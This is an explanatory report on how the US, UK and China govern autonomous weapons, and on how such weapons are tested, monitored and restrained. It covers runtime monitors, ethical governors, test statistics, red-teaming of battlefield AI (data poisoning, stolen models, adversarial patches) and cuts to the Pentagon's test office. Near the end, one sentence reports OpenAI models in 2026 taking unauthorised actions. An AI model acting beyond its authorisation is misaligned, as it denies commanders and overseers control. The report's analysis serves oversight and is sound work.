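The 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons expanded it from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart of the decisions officials have to make and a working group to coordinate reviews, but imposed no major new limits on development, Breaking Defense reported. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) concluded that the revision clarified the policy without changing it substantially. *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (Klare, 2023) said the new text seemed designed to make deployment easier. Both assessments can be right, because a clear route to approval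 encourages developers to apply.

The directive is also an internal order, so the defense secretary can replace it without a vote in Congress. The protection it offers depends heavily on who holds that office.

### The push for speed in 2026

Pete Hegseth set different priorities in an AI strategy memo on 9 January 2026. Basumallik and colleagues quote the memo's statements that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean that a system pursues the goals its developers or users intend.

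It is reasonable to count delay as a risk, since soldiers can die while a useful defence against drones awaits approval, and a rival may field its own weapons first. But how this risk compares with the risk of using an imperfect program depends greatly on the use. An imperfect program that sorts maintenance records wastes someone's afternoon, while one in the missile-hunting drone could destroy a lorry full of refugees. A single ranking of the two risks for all military AI is therefore a poor guide to autonomous weapons, where errors do the most harm.

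The memo did not repeal Directive 3000.09, so senior officials can still refuse a weapon that has not passed adequate tests. But it may affect how they use that power, because an official who delays a weapon now has to justify the delay to a secretary who has said in writing that he prefers speed.

Trump's memorandum of 5 June gives safety more room. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and tells agencies to adopt AI faster. But the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines those terms:

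- A *reliable* system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- A *robust* system keeps up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended operating conditions.
- A *steerable* system is one whose internal behaviour people can shape so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- A *controllable* system is one that people can monitor and correct as needed.

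If applied strictly to weapons, the last definition could require more than the current directive does. The missile-hunting drone has no communications link, so nobody can monitor or correct it after launch. Officials could still permit it by interpreting "as needed" loosely, or by counting the limits set before launch as control. They could also require such a drone to be able to receive an order to stop, though jamming might block the order.

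The memorandum gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered yearly reviews after that. Under the update, the department is to adopt AI carefully and choose systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The chain of command is the line of people through whom lawful authority passes, so an AI system that attacked something outside its orders would violate this requirement. The memorandum does not state that a person must approve each attack.

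The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable a system troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Trump issued it during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, and "respect the chain of command" can be read as a demand on suppliers as well as software.

AP reported a more cautious view from Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command. He could imagine AI choosing what to hit, but only if people were confident that it would deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". That confidence depends on evidence from tests.

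CSIS points out that the yearly review puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described a June argument in Washington over whether the existing safeguards were adequate. Three months after the deadline, news outlets had still not reported the outcome. It seems unlikely that the department changed the text without publicity, given the attention the directive has received. Until a new version appears, nobody outside government can tell whether officials have kept the two-stage review or the standard of appropriate human judgment. US targeting doctrine, revised in April, already anticipates that fully autonomous systems may be needed.

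### What Congress requires

Congress has mostly demanded information. Through successive annual defence acts, it has added three duties:

- The secretary must tell the defence committees about any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, with a description and an explanation. The Congressional Research Service traces this duty to the act for fiscal 2024.
- The department must report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The fiscal 2025 act introduced this report, which has to include weapons that received a waiver.
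- The department must notify the committees within 30 days when it waives the directive. The notice has to be unclassified and give the reason, the weapon and the expected length of the waiver, though officials may add a classified annex. This duty comes from the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, which also adds legal reviews to the annual report.

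None of these duties lets Congress block a weapon. A waiver notice may arrive a month after the decision, when troops could already be using the weapon. The notices still make it harder to use waivers routinely to avoid the review, because someone has to defend each one in writing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the law does not require another notice when the department extends a waiver beyond the expected date. They suggest requiring one, and also suggest that Congress consider writing all or part of the directive into law.

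The 2026 act also contains broader AI provisions with long timetables. A Pentagon team has until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, and until January 2028 to assess the major AI systems already in use. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and systems still in research or testing do not count. A specialised targeting model with a few dozen users could therefore fall outside the requirement. A separate committee of senior officials must report by 31 January 2027 on advanced AI, including guardrails that maintain human decision-making. At the end of June 2026, there was no public sign that the department had set it up.

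The two chambers have proposed going further in the defence bill for fiscal 2027. The House committee's text would give the department a year to update its policy, with procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. The Senate committee's text is much more detailed and would write minimum requirements into law. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not directly address waivers, so if it became law as it stood, it would be unclear whether the deputy secretary could still waive the review.

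These descriptions reflect the texts as of early July. Negotiators were still working on a joint version of the whole bill in November, and the final provisions could be quite different.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced a stricter bill on 8 June. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) would make a designated commander accountable for each attack or type of attack, whatever part AI played in it. The commander would have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control", a stronger phrase than the directive's. The department would also have to keep records of how a weapon selected its targets and what its operators did, in enough detail to investigate an attack.

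The bill's most important provision would bar an uncrewed weapon that loses its communications link from choosing a target that no authorised person had selected. Terminal guidance towards a target already chosen would remain legal, but the missile-hunting drone would be banned. The bill would thus forbid one of the main uses developers see for autonomy under jamming. That makes it hard to pass while the Pentagon wants large numbers of drones for a war against an enemy with strong jammers.

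The bill's rule on accountability is less precise. The designated commander is the highest-ranking officer with operational or administrative command over the weapon. In a large operation, that could be a general who knows little about a particular attack. The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, separately from the defence bill.

### Do weapons projects follow the AI guidelines?

In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published a study of how well the Pentagon applies its own guidelines for responsible AI, which are broader than Directive 3000.09. The department issued a memo in 2021 with six tenets, on matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring, and a plan in 2022 with 64 efforts to put the tenets into practice.

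GAO surveyed 10 parts of the department, each about one AI project. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the projects included weapons and tools that identify targets, process surveillance data and help with tactical decisions. The department is developing more than 300 AI projects.

Most respondents had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets. But four of the ten told GAO that their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment.

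A team that looks for risks will usually find some, so the last figure is not necessarily bad news, and the four teams that reported none may deserve more attention. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, because teams cannot correct problems they are not watching for. However, some of the projects were at an early stage, and their teams may not have planned that far ahead.

Ten projects are also too few to estimate how common these problems are. Even if GAO had picked them at random, four out of ten would be consistent with anything from about 12% to 74% of all projects. GAO did not pick them at random, and it relied on what officials reported about their own work. The survey shows that some projects do not fully follow the guidelines, but not how many, or whether any autonomous weapon has violated Directive 3000.09.

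GAO's findings about the department's central AI office are firmer because they rest on dates and staff numbers. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts were still incomplete in April 2026. The office's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February. A council meant to coordinate the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that more cooperation could have eased problems they had during the gap.

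The division's officials said other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority. The office was also being reorganised under the under secretary for research and engineering, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the empty posts during the reorganisation.

Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO study, told KJZZ that the tenets are in a memo and do not have the force of a department instruction. For autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however, Directive 3000.09 requires AI to be consistent with the department's ethical principles and the 2022 plan. It also directs the central AI office to issue guidance on testing such AI and to help turn the principles into requirements that testers can check. A staff shortage in that office could therefore weaken the review of weapons, even if every official follows the directive.

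GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the staffing shortage. The department agreed with both, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out two older recommendations, one of which was to decide who should identify its AI workforce and by when. The department had partly agreed with the workforce recommendation in its comments on GAO's draft report and produced a plan for that work in August 2024, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open in September 2025.

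### Britain and China

JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, applies to AI throughout defence, including office software, whereas the American Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons. JSP 936 can therefore cover a decision-support system that proposes targets, which the American directive leaves out. But a weapon that uses simple rules to choose its own targets may contain no AI, and would then need safeguards other than JSP 936.

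JSP 936 puts into practice five ethical principles that the UK Ministry of Defence adopted in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. The ministry also has senior officers for responsible AI in its branches. *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) describes their work. Outsiders can examine the report, but it is weaker evidence than an audit like GAO's because the officers are reporting on their own organisation.

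The British government says that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. But the appropriate human involvement that its 2022 policy requires can be either live supervision or limits that people set in advance. The missile-hunting drone could therefore meet the requirement if its users restricted its area, flight time and targets. In practice, the British standard may permit much the same weapons as the American one.

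China has stated its position mainly in diplomatic papers. Its 2022 working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons separates "unacceptable" systems from "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable system has at least five features: it is lethal, it operates without human intervention throughout its task, nobody can stop it after launch, it strikes indiscriminately, and its learning takes it beyond what people expect. Acceptable systems stay under human control, and people can suspend them at any time.

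Few militaries would want a weapon with all five unacceptable features. The missile-hunting drone would not count as unacceptable if it can reliably distinguish its targets, or if its software stays fixed after launch. But it would not fit China's description of an acceptable weapon either, because nobody could suspend it without a link. Most of the disputed weapons fit neither of the paper's two categories.

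The paper also sets out what China would accept in negotiations, which may differ from what its commanders are allowed to do. China has not published an equivalent of Directive 3000.09 that specifies who approves an autonomous weapon or what tests it must pass. It may have secret rules, since the Communist Party has reason to want them given its concern with controlling the army. Outsiders cannot check such rules, so a Chinese promise of human control is harder to assess than the American policy, even though that policy has loopholes.

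### The legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states that study, develop, buy or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain and China belong to the protocol. The United States doesn't, but its own policy requires a similar legal review, and Directive 3000.09 applies it to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

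Lawyers usually start by asking whether a treaty bans the type of weapon outright, as treaties do for chemical weapons. They then ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that users cannot direct it at a military target or limit its effects. A rifle passes these tests wherever soldiers use it. A soldier who murders a prisoner with one commits a crime, but the rifle is still a lawful weapon.

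An autonomous weapon is harder to separate from its use. As the earlier example showed, a detector's alarms can be nearly all correct against an armoured column but mostly wrong over a town, so lawyers could reasonably accept the same weapon in one place and reject it in the other. A useful review of such a weapon has to set conditions on place, time and type of target, and commanders have to observe them.

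Lawyers also need results from tests in conditions like those of the planned attacks, and engineers who can explain the results. If developers retrain the software, the old results may no longer apply. A weapon that kept learning after launch would be even harder to review, because it might change after the lawyers had examined it.

Article 36 does not create an international inspector or require states to publish their reviews. A state can therefore formally comply with a superficial review, and other states may never know. The Pentagon's annual report now includes legal reviews, which gives Congress at least some means of checking their quality.

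Hegseth has already shortened the process for counter-drone weapons. His memo of 28 September 2026 calls for legal reviews within 10 days of lawyers receiving the information they need. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and that officials who reject a request must sign an explanation. When tests point to low or manageable risk, officials are to give interim approval while the longer paperwork continues. The department says the memo does not change existing rules on using these weapons in operations.

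Ten days may be enough for the legal review of a new version of a familiar gun that shoots at drones over an empty range. Machine-learning software that must tell a hostile drone from a small civilian aircraft is much less likely to get an adequate review in that time, unless testing is finished before the ten days begin. Many counter-drone weapons would also be exempt from the senior review, because they are operator-supervised and defend a base or ship against objects. For those weapons, the legal review is one of the few remaining chances for someone outside the project to insist on limits.

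## How do military researchers test and restrain these weapons?

Engineers restrain an autonomous weapon by limiting where, when and what it may attack, and by adding simple programs that override the AI when the weapon comes close to breaking a rule. These measures work well for rules that instruments can check, such as staying inside an area or above the ground. Nobody has an equally dependable way to enforce a rule against killing civilians. Testing cannot fully make up for this, because showing that serious errors are rare takes tens of thousands of trials, and developers keep changing the software. In the United States, the independent office that oversees such tests lost at least two-thirds of its civilian posts in 2025.

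### Limits built into the weapon

Take the drone that hunts missile lorries in an area 10 kilometres across. Its designers can build in several limits, and only some of them depend on the AI judging correctly:

| Limit | How it works | Does it depend on the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary in space | A program compares the drone's position with a stored map area and blocks attacks outside it | No, if the position comes from satellite signals or motion sensors; partly, if the drone navigates by camera |
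| Time limit | A clock ends the mission | No |
| Permitted target classes | The drone may attack only objects that its detector labels as missile lorries | Yes, entirely |
| Lost-link behaviour | A timer detects radio silence, and the drone turns back, lands or carries on | Not for turning back; yes, if it carries on hunting |
| Abort command | An operator sends a coded signal that cancels the attack | No, but it needs a working link and an operator who has noticed the problem |
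| Arming interlock | A barrier keeps the warhead from exploding until sensors register a launch and a safe distance | No |

Arming interlocks are much older than AI. US fuze standards call for at least two independent safety features that respond to different physical conditions, such as acceleration at launch and airflow in flight, so a single fault should not arm the warhead. Designers could also keep the warhead unarmed until the drone is inside its permitted area. This would protect the launch crew and people along the route, but not civilians inside the area.

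Simple limits on a drone's search area and flight time can still reduce the harm from the AI's mistakes. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of civilian vehicles and the drone passes 1,000 of them, there will be about ten false alarms. A smaller area and a shorter flight might reduce the number of vehicles to 100 and the false alarms to about one, even though the detector is no more accurate. However, the drone will also miss more real targets.

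Each of these limits can fail. An enemy can transmit false satellite signals that make the drone miscalculate its position and attack outside the boundary. Someone can enter the wrong coordinates. When the time limit expires, the drone is still carrying explosives, and its designers have to decide whether it should fly home, disarm itself or crash in a field. A boundary also doesn't protect civilians if the user draws it around them, as Russia apparently did at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

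### Runtime assurance and the F-16

Runtime assurance adds a simple, separately checked program that overrides a complex one when the system nears a forbidden state. The complex program may be a neural network that nobody can fully verify, so engineers verify the monitor that detects danger, the backup action, and the switch to that backup.

The best-known example is the automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which the US Air Force began fielding on F-16 fighters in 2014. It guards against errors by human pilots, but it works the same way whoever or whatever is flying:

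1. The system reads the jet's position, speed and direction.
2. It looks up the terrain ahead in a stored digital map and adds a safety margin.
3. It calculates where the jet would go if it started a fixed recovery at that moment, rolling upright and pulling up at about five times the force of gravity.
4. If that path clears the terrain, the system leaves the controls alone and repeats the calculation a moment later.
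5. If the path touches the safety margin, the system takes control and flies the recovery.
6. Once the jet is clear of the ground, the pilot gets control back. The pilot can also override the system.

A simplified calculation shows when it would act. Suppose the jet is diving at 45 degrees at 250 metres a second. If it takes a second to roll upright, it loses about 180 metres in that time. The pull-up then follows an arc that costs a further

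*v*²(1 − cos *θ*) / *a*,

where *v* is the speed, *θ* the dive angle and *a* the upward acceleration left after subtracting gravity, about 39 metres per second squared. That comes to roughly 470 metres. At 2,000 metres above flat ground the system would do nothing, and at about 650 metres plus the safety margin it would take over. Waiting so long is deliberate. If the system interrupted ordinary low flying, pilots would want to switch it off.

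In 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and his jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it out of a dive. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

The rule "do not hit the ground" suits this method unusually well because the ground is mapped before take-off and does not move, and climbing is nearly always safe. The map can still be wrong, for instance if it leaves out a new radio mast, but engineers can measure such errors in advance.

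The rule "Do not hit civilians" has few of these advantages. A monitor would first have to recognise people in the camera image, which takes an object detector much like the one it is supposed to check. The monitor would then tend to make the same mistakes and be too complex to verify. Most weapons do have a safe action, which is to hold fire, but the monitor has no reliable signal for when to use it. Holding fire can also be dangerous, for example on a ship under missile attack.

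The legal rule is also more complicated than the slogan, because attackers must weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, which no instrument measures.

Engineers can enforce simpler substitute rules, such as "do not attack within 500 metres of a listed hospital", which requires only a map and a position. This rule would protect the listed hospital but not a clinic that moved into a school last week. A ban on all attacks in built-up areas would protect more people but also rule out more lawful targets, so choosing the substitute is largely a decision for commanders and lawyers.

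### The ethical governor

In the late 2000s Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, proposed a similar check for the laws of war. His "ethical governor", which the Army Research Office funded, would sit between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out. Arkin expressed the laws of war and the rules of engagement as logical statements. The governor blocks an attack if any prohibition applies, or if no order calls for the attack. Otherwise, it estimates the civilian harm and searches for a weapon or firing position that would cause less.

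Arkin argued that such a robot might eventually behave better than soldiers do, because it feels no fear or anger and doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself.

*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, returns to one of Arkin's original test cases. A drone may attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside kill zones that people have set. It finds a convoy in one of these zones, with a hospital close by to the west, an apartment building to the north and a taxi parked to the south. A governor could reject a large bomb here, or hold fire until the convoy has moved on.

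The governor applies its rules only after the drone has identified the convoy and the hospital. If the detector mistakes refugees' lorries for an enemy convoy, the governor will apply the rules for an enemy convoy to them. It can therefore help prevent some bad decisions, but it offers little protection against misidentification. Arkin's group demonstrated the governor in simulation, and no armed force is publicly known to have put one in a weapon.

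### ASIMOV

DARPA's ASIMOV programme tries to measure how well a weapon would follow ethical standards. It seeks benchmarks for how ethically difficult a proposed use is and how ready a given system is for it (DARPA, *ASIMOV*). DARPA invited bids in January 2024. That December, it announced seven contracts, each for a different approach (DARPA, 2024). In *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, Keller compares the intended scale to the technology readiness levels that engineers have used since the 1970s. He says the programme lasts 24 months, so the earliest contracts should be ending about now.

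Nobody can directly test the claim that a weapon acts ethically. Arkin and colleagues have published the outline of one approach, which breaks this claim into five, one for each of the Pentagon's principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable). They keep dividing these into smaller claims until they reach some that a test can support or refute.

The weapon then gets a score for each principle. For responsibility, 0 means that the proposed use is illegal and 1 means that it meets the legal minimum, as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers mean that it exceeds that minimum. A score can also include letters for conduct that the law does not require, such as an "A" for deliberately reducing civilian harm below the legal limit. Part of the score comes from the weapon's design and the difficulty of the mission. The rest comes from how the weapon behaves in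 many simulated versions of the mission, including how well it senses its targets.

This is more useful than a general promise that a weapon is ethical, because a critic can ask which small claim failed and in which simulated scene. But the paper reports no test results, and it describes its diagram of claims as still under development. Two of its four authors work for Lockheed Martin, a weapons maker whose own products could one day be scored this way. A single grade may also hide the judgments behind it, such as how many avoided deaths amount to one step up the scale.

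The team's diagram builds on British work, from the University of York, on assurance cases, which are structured arguments that link a safety claim to its evidence. An assurance case makes gaps in the evidence easier to see but does not supply what is missing. York has also published AMLAS, a procedure for making an assurance case for a machine-learning component. It requires developers to state the intended conditions of use before they collect training data, which makes it harder to move a weapon from open country to a town without anyone noticing the change. AMLAS is civilian guidance, and the AERoS process adapts it for swarms.

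### Monitors, guarantees and attacks

Researchers in Assured Autonomy, an earlier DARPA programme, now ended, looked for ways to keep checking systems that contain machine learning, both before and during use. They developed tools that prove limits on what small neural networks can output, and monitors that detect unfamiliar conditions. One team worked with a Boeing network that used a camera to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centre line of a runway. The team added monitors and a simple backup that could slow or stop the aircraft, which together kept it safe even when the network was faulty.

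That result is encouraging for steering and navigation. It applies less well to targeting because it depends on things instruments can locate, such as a runway edge or the ground.

DARPA launched AI Quantified in 2024 to seek mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do. Testers today can report that a detector was right on 95% of a set of images, but they cannot calculate from this how well it will do in a town that none of the images show. The programme is testing whether better mathematics and measurement can support such predictions, first for single problems and then for classes of problems. Any guarantee will rest on assumptions about how the new conditions resemble the old, and an enemy will try to make those assumptions false.

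Weapons testers do not yet have such guarantees. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the necessary methods and tools as still emerging.

SABER deals with deliberate attacks on the AI itself. An enemy might corrupt the training data, steal a copy of the model to study its weaknesses, or put a printed patch on a vehicle that makes the detector miss it. Researchers have shown such attacks in simulations and controlled trials. DARPA concedes that nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings, and that the risks to battlefield AI therefore "remain largely unknown". SABER is meant to build an exemplary red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses. ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program* reports that the program will cover autonomous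 aircraft and ground vehicles that could enter service within a few years.

SABER's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, is most interested in how an enemy might exploit several weaknesses together, according to DARPA. For example, jamming a drone's link and then showing it a decoy could do more than either alone. DARPA's descriptions of SABER give its plans but no findings. A red team can prove that a system has a weakness by breaking it, but can't prove that it has none, because the team may have missed the right attack.

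### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a weapon has a fixed chance *p* of attacking the wrong object in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials in a row without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean run, testers usually set this chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small values of *p*, the solution is very close to *p* = 3/*n*. If the true error rate were higher than that, *n* trials without an error would happen less than 5% of the time. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*.

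| Trials without an error | Error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

At 20 trials a day, 30,000 trials take just over four years. If each trial destroyed a $30,000 drone, the drones alone would cost $900 million. A single error raises the number of trials needed to about 47,000. Even a weapon that met the standard of 1 in 10,000 could still hit about ten wrong targets in 100,000 attacks.

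Testers can save money by flying a drone's camera and software over targets without attacking them. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) suggests adapting test safety rules because uncrewed systems put fewer lives at risk than crewed ones. That would make more trials practical, though a stray drone can still hurt people on the ground.

Making the trials independent is harder. A detector might make no errors in 100 flights at each of 300 sites. But if its errors depend mostly on the site, for example because one kind of farm roof resembles a missile launcher, the repeat flights add very little evidence. The testers effectively have about 300 trials, and can only say that the error rate is below 1 in 100.

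The result also applies only to the kinds of places and targets in the test. An enemy who learns which camouflage fools the detector will use it every time, and the error rate measured on the test range will then be a poor predictor of the error rate in combat.

### Simulation and software updates

A simulator can run 30,000 attacks in a day. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon's operational test office, says that live tests of every combat scenario are "simply not feasible" and that simulations can fill some of the gap, but that testers must keep checking simulations against physical tests.

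That condition limits what a simulation can prove. Suppose one real attack in 500 involves something the simulator leaves out, such as an unusual kind of smoke, and the weapon always fails when it occurs. The real error rate will be at least 1 in 500 even after a million perfect simulated attacks. Testers would need about 30,000 real trials to show, without simulation, that such omissions matter in fewer than 1 attack in 10,000, and they use simulation to avoid running that many.

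Simulation is much better at finding errors than at proving that they are rare. Testers can vary the light, the angle and the traffic thousands of times in simulation, then use their few live trials on the conditions in which the simulated weapon did worst. They also need to test the whole weapon because, as CNAS warns, technical scores for a component may not match how a system performs in an operation.

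After a software update, test results for the old version may not apply to the new one. A team that released an update every week would need more than 4,000 trials a day without a failure to support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for each version. Developers can run the old and new versions on the same recorded images, and if the outputs match, some of the old evidence still applies. This helps less when they retrain a detector, because they do so to change its outputs.

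Updates may soon come even faster. In a 2023 trial in Britain, researchers from Australia, the UK and the US retrained drones' target-recognition models during flight. Rapid retraining helps a force respond to new camouflage, but it leaves almost no time for testing unless the force limits the changes to a narrow part of the software.

*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022), a sheet from the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO), says it is impossible to test all operating conditions and urges monitoring after fielding. DOT&E, which oversees the Pentagon's operational testing, now wants to use data from contractors' trials, early development and actual operations as well as its own tests. This would give testers many more cases, but contractors have a stake in the results, and data from operations arrive only after the weapon has been used on people.

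*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that many methods from AI research do not suit the Pentagon, because one organisation develops the system and another tests it. A company's engineers can inspect the training data and change the model when they find a fault, but government testers may receive only the finished product. Giving testers access to the data and model is probably better than merging the two roles, because the separation makes testers more independent.

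### The cuts at the Pentagon's test office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after scandals including rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam. The armed services run most tests themselves. DOT&E oversees the tests and reports its own judgment to the defense secretary and Congress.

The Pentagon's operational testing office was already struggling to test AI before it lost staff. In December 2024 it issued a manual on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, partly to carry out Directive 3000.09. A month later, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against new technologies, including AI.

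On 27 May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians. Figures in a table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts that May, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) cites the same study for a higher starting figure of 126 posts, 106 of them filled. The initial cut was therefore between two-thirds and three-quarters. The land warfare team fell from 19 posts to 4 and had recovered only to 5, while the Army was preparing to speed up work on its autonomous vehicles and artillery.

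The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth's memo, justifies the change by citing an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. It attributes the figure of 30 to an internal study. Hegseth expected to save about $300 million a year. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) quotes his broader argument from November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

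Delay carries risks, but commanders can manage the added risk of buying a weapon faster only if someone tells them how it fails. An autonomous weapon's mistakes may also harm civilians who gain nothing from its early delivery.

GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know, and GAO noted gaps in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. A work stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

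The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, so staff shortages do not explain the whole drop. More troubling, DOT&E oversaw only 15 of about 110 fast-track programmes in February 2026, and its staff worried that the services might use the fast track to avoid tests the law would otherwise require. Autonomous weapons that the Pentagon buys in a hurry could easily end up among these fast-track programmes.

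GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with undocumented faults, but it identified no case of this happening. According to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials thought the cuts might weaken DOT&E's second opinions without affecting safety, since the services would go on testing. Carroll Quade, then the acting director, wrote in DOT&E's annual report that the office had remained objective and independent. The second opinion matters a good deal for autonomous weapons, though, because a service that wants a weapon chooses many of the conditions for testing it.

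Congress has pushed back, so far with limited effect. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. In an August 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and other members of Congress said GAO's audit showed that the department was not meeting this requirement (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They also said the department had acted on none of the 13 recommendations GAO made in December 2025, which included involving testers earlier and testing in repeated short rounds. According to GAO, the department had fully agreed with seven of them.

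On 30 July 2026, DOT&E also removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its public website. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that readers now need a Defense Department access card to open them. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* quotes the department's explanation that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles".

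That danger is plausible for new reports, but it is a weak reason to withdraw old ones. Adversaries have had years to download them, and POGO, a watchdog group, has since archived them publicly. The main effect may be on future weapons, because outside experts will find it harder to learn whether a new autonomous drone passed its tests.

### Spending on restraint and on weapons

Nobody publishes a total for spending on restraint, and much of it would be hard to separate out. A test that finds a recognition error makes a weapon both safer for civilians and more effective. Weapons programmes also pay for testing from their own budgets. The figures that exist allow only rough comparisons:

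| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| One of the seven ASIMOV contracts | $8 million |
| Extra money for DOT&E to oversee fast-track programmes, fiscal 2024 | $10.6 million |
| Hegseth's expected savings from the DOT&E cuts | $300 million a year |
| Budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), fiscal 2026 | $226 million |
| Request for DAWG, fiscal 2027 | $54.6 billion |

*Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports an $8 million ASIMOV contract for a company called CoVar. If all seven ASIMOV contracts were that size, the program would cost $56 million over two years, or $28 million a year. That is about an eighth of DAWG's 2026 budget, but only 0.05% of its 2027 request. The 2026 comparison is fairer because Congress has not approved most of the 2027 request.

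Cutting the test office, DOT&E, was supposed to save more than DAWG received in 2026. The reported size of the cut implies that the office lost nearly 80% of its budget. If so, it has roughly $75 million a year left to oversee 173 programmes, most of them ordinary ships, aircraft, vehicles and missiles. Even the $4 billion that Congress might give DAWG for 2027 would be more than 50 times that amount.

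## Can an AI-controlled weapon be relied on to follow orders?

An AI-controlled weapon can follow some orders much more reliably than others. Instruments can enforce a deadline or a boundary, but following an order about which objects to attack depends on the weapon's ability to recognise them. Today's weapons mostly break orders by mistake. The most capable general-purpose AI models raise a further concern, because in 2026 OpenAI's models repeatedly took actions that nobody had authorised. A weapon that always obeyed would also be dangerous, because it would carry out unlawful orders.

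### One order and five conditions

*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) defines alignment, for military AI, as the degree to which a system's behaviour fits the goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement that human commanders set. That is too broad to test directly, so it helps to split obedience into five conditions:

1. The commander expresses the order precisely.
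2. The system interprets the order as the commander meant it.
3. The system matches the order correctly to the scene in front of it.
4. The system keeps to the order when conditions change.
5. The commander can revoke the order.

Suppose a commander launches a drone at 14:00 with the order "attack armoured vehicles in this area until 18:00, not near the hospital". If each of the five conditions held in 99% of missions, independently of the others, at least one would still fail in roughly one mission out of 20.

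### Ambiguous words and badly stated goals

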